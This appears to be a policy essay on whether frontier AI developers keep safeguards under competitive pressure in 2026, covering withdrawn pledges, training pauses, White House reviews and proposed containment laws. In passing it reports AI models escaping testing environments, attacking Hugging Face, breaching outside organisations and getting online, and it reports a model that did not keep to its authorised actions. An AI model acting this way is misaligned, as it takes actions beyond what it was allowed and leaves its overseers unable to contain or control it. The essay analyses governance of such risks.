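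The timing supports the pessimists. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the pledge before it had been forced to stop, because it expected the pledge to become too burdensome. It made a similar but smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, when it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards rather than from theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take its reasoning on trust when it revised the standard just before having to meet it.

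However, Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already using in February. To comply with the old policy, it had built filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests. A promise that a company later withdraws can therefore still be useful if the company has already built the safeguard.

### Rival clauses at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow for their safeguards to depend on what competitors do. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes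 some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and three companies with clauses like OpenAI's all score 80. If a fourth company releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40, each of the three could argue for going down to 41. The clause limits how far safeguards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful developer. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop the decline much earlier, although OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

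If every leading company made Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, and could check on the others, they could all adopt stricter safeguards without any of them falling behind. Checking is the hard part because each company would need evidence about models that its competitors haven't released.

### Pauses after accidents

The companies also stopped work on several occasions in 2026.

| Decision | What came before it | How long it lasted |
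|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses the training that prepares its newest models for release (August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The same attack, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments (August) | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments |
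| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A model in training got online and used a public chatbot | At most four weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI gave up the planned October release |

All the training pauses came after a model had escaped. By then the companies had reasons to stop that had little to do with the race. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the July attack and called the company's decision to keep testing after signs of trouble "reckless", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Another breach would have damaged the company far more than the first. Before the attack, when there was no outside scrutiny, OpenAI had restarted the same tests within days of a serious warning.

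OpenAI's threshold for stopping work fell after July. It paused work on all its most capable models even though the September model had only asked a chatbot questions. The pause was short, but it led to the switch to offline training, which has no fixed end date. Business Standard reports that OpenAI intends to continue training offline until it has adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company showing restraint before any outsider was hurt. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Customers had not complained, and a rival might have released such a model with a warning. But OpenAI made the decision in the same month as its second training pause and the Senate inquiry, when a misbehaving product would have been especially embarrassing.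 It could also keep selling the original Astra, which was less than a month old.

A company that pauses training for two weeks keeps its customers and the revenue from its existing models, and loses mainly time. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, six days after it ended the hold on its largest training run, and the model still set records. The extra monitoring may cost more than the pause in the long run because OpenAI pays for it every day.

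xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause began. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accepted some delay while competitors continued, which counts against the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping. But their pauses lasted only weeks, and companies would find it much harder to accept holding each new model in a container for six months of tests.

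### Delays that the government asked for

Some of the restraint in 2026 came at the government's request. In April, after Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, the White House asked it not to widen access further. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the government had no specific legal power to block a release and no defined threshold for doing so, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. Officials also worried that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers and the government at once. If they were right, Anthropic gave up less by limiting access than it seemed to, because it could not have supplied everyone anyway.

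In June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" for the time being, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Both companies accepted delays to products that were ready to sell, which suggests that they will accept a costly restriction when the government imposes it, even without a law. However, each had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House.

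President Trump made these reviews more formal with an executive order on 2 June. Developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the standards were confidential and neither side had to publish the results or confirm that a review had happened. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell whether the review changed the model or its safeguards.

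### Calls to slow down together

If companies are afraid to stop alone, they should be willing to stop together, and many of their employees have asked for something close to this. In July, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories feared that AI that develops AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, since these don't yet exist, but they did not call for an immediate one.

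Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, which urged developers to slow down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can find problems, but their presence doesn't slow a company down, so neither company had yet given up any speed.

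Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call, suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can clearly hold back one model without an agreement, as OpenAI also did with GPT-6.1. It is much less clear that every company would hold back a model that could put it ahead of its competitors.

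Trump rejected the idea, calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Investors seem to have taken the leaders more seriously. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after the essay. Calling for a slowdown may therefore have cost the companies something, although share prices fall for many reasons.

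Two weeks later, on 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and does not rule out regulation. But it is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Nothing in the reported terms would slow a company's AI development or require it to isolate a model.

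Companies would find it hard to go beyond this by themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law unless a government approves the arrangement. A company that cheated could also train in secret for months before the others noticed, which is why the July letter concentrated on tools for pacing AI development. Companies could therefore be reluctant to slow down alone and still sincerely want to slow down together. A better test of their sincerity is how they respond when lawmakers offer them a binding rule.

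### What the existing laws require

The California and New York laws are mostly about openness, and neither requires isolation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It partly covers models before release, because developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using them internally and send the state regular summaries. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

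Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. An auditor could therefore catch a company that promised an air gap and failed to maintain it, but could not object if the company had never promised one.

Any law built on company policies has the same weakness, because a developer that thinks a safeguard has become too expensive can rewrite its framework instead of breaking it. SB 53 makes this a little harder by requiring developers to publish and justify any important change. But Anthropic gave detailed reasons when it dropped its pledge in February, so a duty to explain would not have stopped it.

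The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the European and Californian rules. Risk assessment under the Act's code of practice starts during development, but the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that never leaves the lab. The Act also doesn't require an air gap. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, nevertheless told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

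European penalties are much larger than the American ones. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, which Anthropic would bring in about every 16 minutes at its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026. At the same rate, the largest European fine would be close to $1 billion. That is more than seven times what Anthropic would lose in a month if a delay sent a twentieth of its revenue to rivals, as in the earlier example. But if the company thought it had only a 10% chance of paying the full fine, the expected cost would be under $100 million, and skipping the safeguard could still look profitable.

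### Proposals for stronger rules

American lawmakers have proposed much stricter laws, but several of the bills would not cover the accidents that prompted them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The maximum penalty is a little over a fifth of Anthropic's daily revenue. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

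A second bill, the American AI Security Act, would replace the voluntary federal reviews with mandatory ones. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Such a review could catch a dangerous product, but it would come too late to protect against a model that escaped during training.

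Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published in October, comes closest to covering containment directly. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, federal standards would address agents that escape from secure testing environments, and independent auditors would have to confirm that a developer met the standards before it released a model. A federal agency would decide what the standards contain.

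The companies have also asked for binding rules. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do, including independent assessments. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the bill, outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

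Anthropic's draft is evidence that it will accept some binding limits if they also apply to its main rivals. In March, Williams and Freund had criticised the company for not pushing hard enough for regulation, given its own argument about collective action. But the draft would also override some state laws, and its threshold for halting a model is high. None of the incidents disclosed so far has caused close to $1 billion in damage, so the government might have struggled to stop a model based on its past behaviour. Anthropic may sincerely support regulation and still prefer rules it expects to meet easily.

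### Inspectors inside the companies

Most audits take place after the company has made its important decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, recommended stationing federal examiners inside the leading developers, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was being built. They would confine themselves to national security and stay out of business decisions.

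The examiners would work from a common hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies would have six months to define the levels and the safeguards for each, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check the scale against real incidents. The scale would suit staged containment well, since the agencies could require an air gap at one level and allow a filtered connection at a lower one. But the proposal doesn't specify the safeguards, so the agencies could also decide that monitoring was enough. Its section on liability covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and would leave liability for ordinary commercial models unchanged.

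Examiners on the premises could see things that published reports leave out, such as an alert that staff dismissed or a test that managers restarted too soon. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper by GovAI researchers, makes a similar case for placing assessors inside companies, because some risks depend on internal systems and habits. The outside organisations OpenAI has invited in already do some of this work, but OpenAI chose them and can end the arrangement. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the bill for mandatory reviews, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

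Examiners who work inside a company may still miss a problem or fail to act on it. Federal examiners worked inside large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. AI examiners would also need rare technical skills, and the companies they inspected could offer them far higher salaries.

Any federal law would have to avoid or override a presidential veto. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI because he considered existing powers sufficient. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Some Republicans are sympathetic. Senator Ted Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties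 could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). As of early December, lawmakers still had not agreed on which proposals to combine or whether a federal law should replace the states' rules.

### The pressure that companies have not yet faced

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown they will stop training for a few weeks after an accident, while they are among the leaders and the public is watching. They have not had to choose between keeping a safeguard and keeping their place in the race. They would face that choice if a rival released a clearly better model during a pause that had to last months because the problem was hard to fix. Anthropic's policy would not require it to keep waiting then, since it would no longer have a lead.

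Public information is also skewed. Companies announce the pauses they are proud of, and accidents reveal some of the safeguards they skipped. If a manager shortens a test to meet a launch date and nothing goes wrong, outsiders never hear about it. The number of announced pauses therefore doesn't show how often companies quietly weaken safeguards.

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside the companies. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy and updates its board every quarter on all these reports, justified or not. If it published the totals and how often safety reviews had delayed a launch, outsiders could see whether breaches became more common when a competitor was about to release a model. If a rival offers a model similar to GPT-6.1 Astra first and OpenAI still holds Astra back until it passes the same tests, that would be much stronger evidence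 of restraint than any pause so far.
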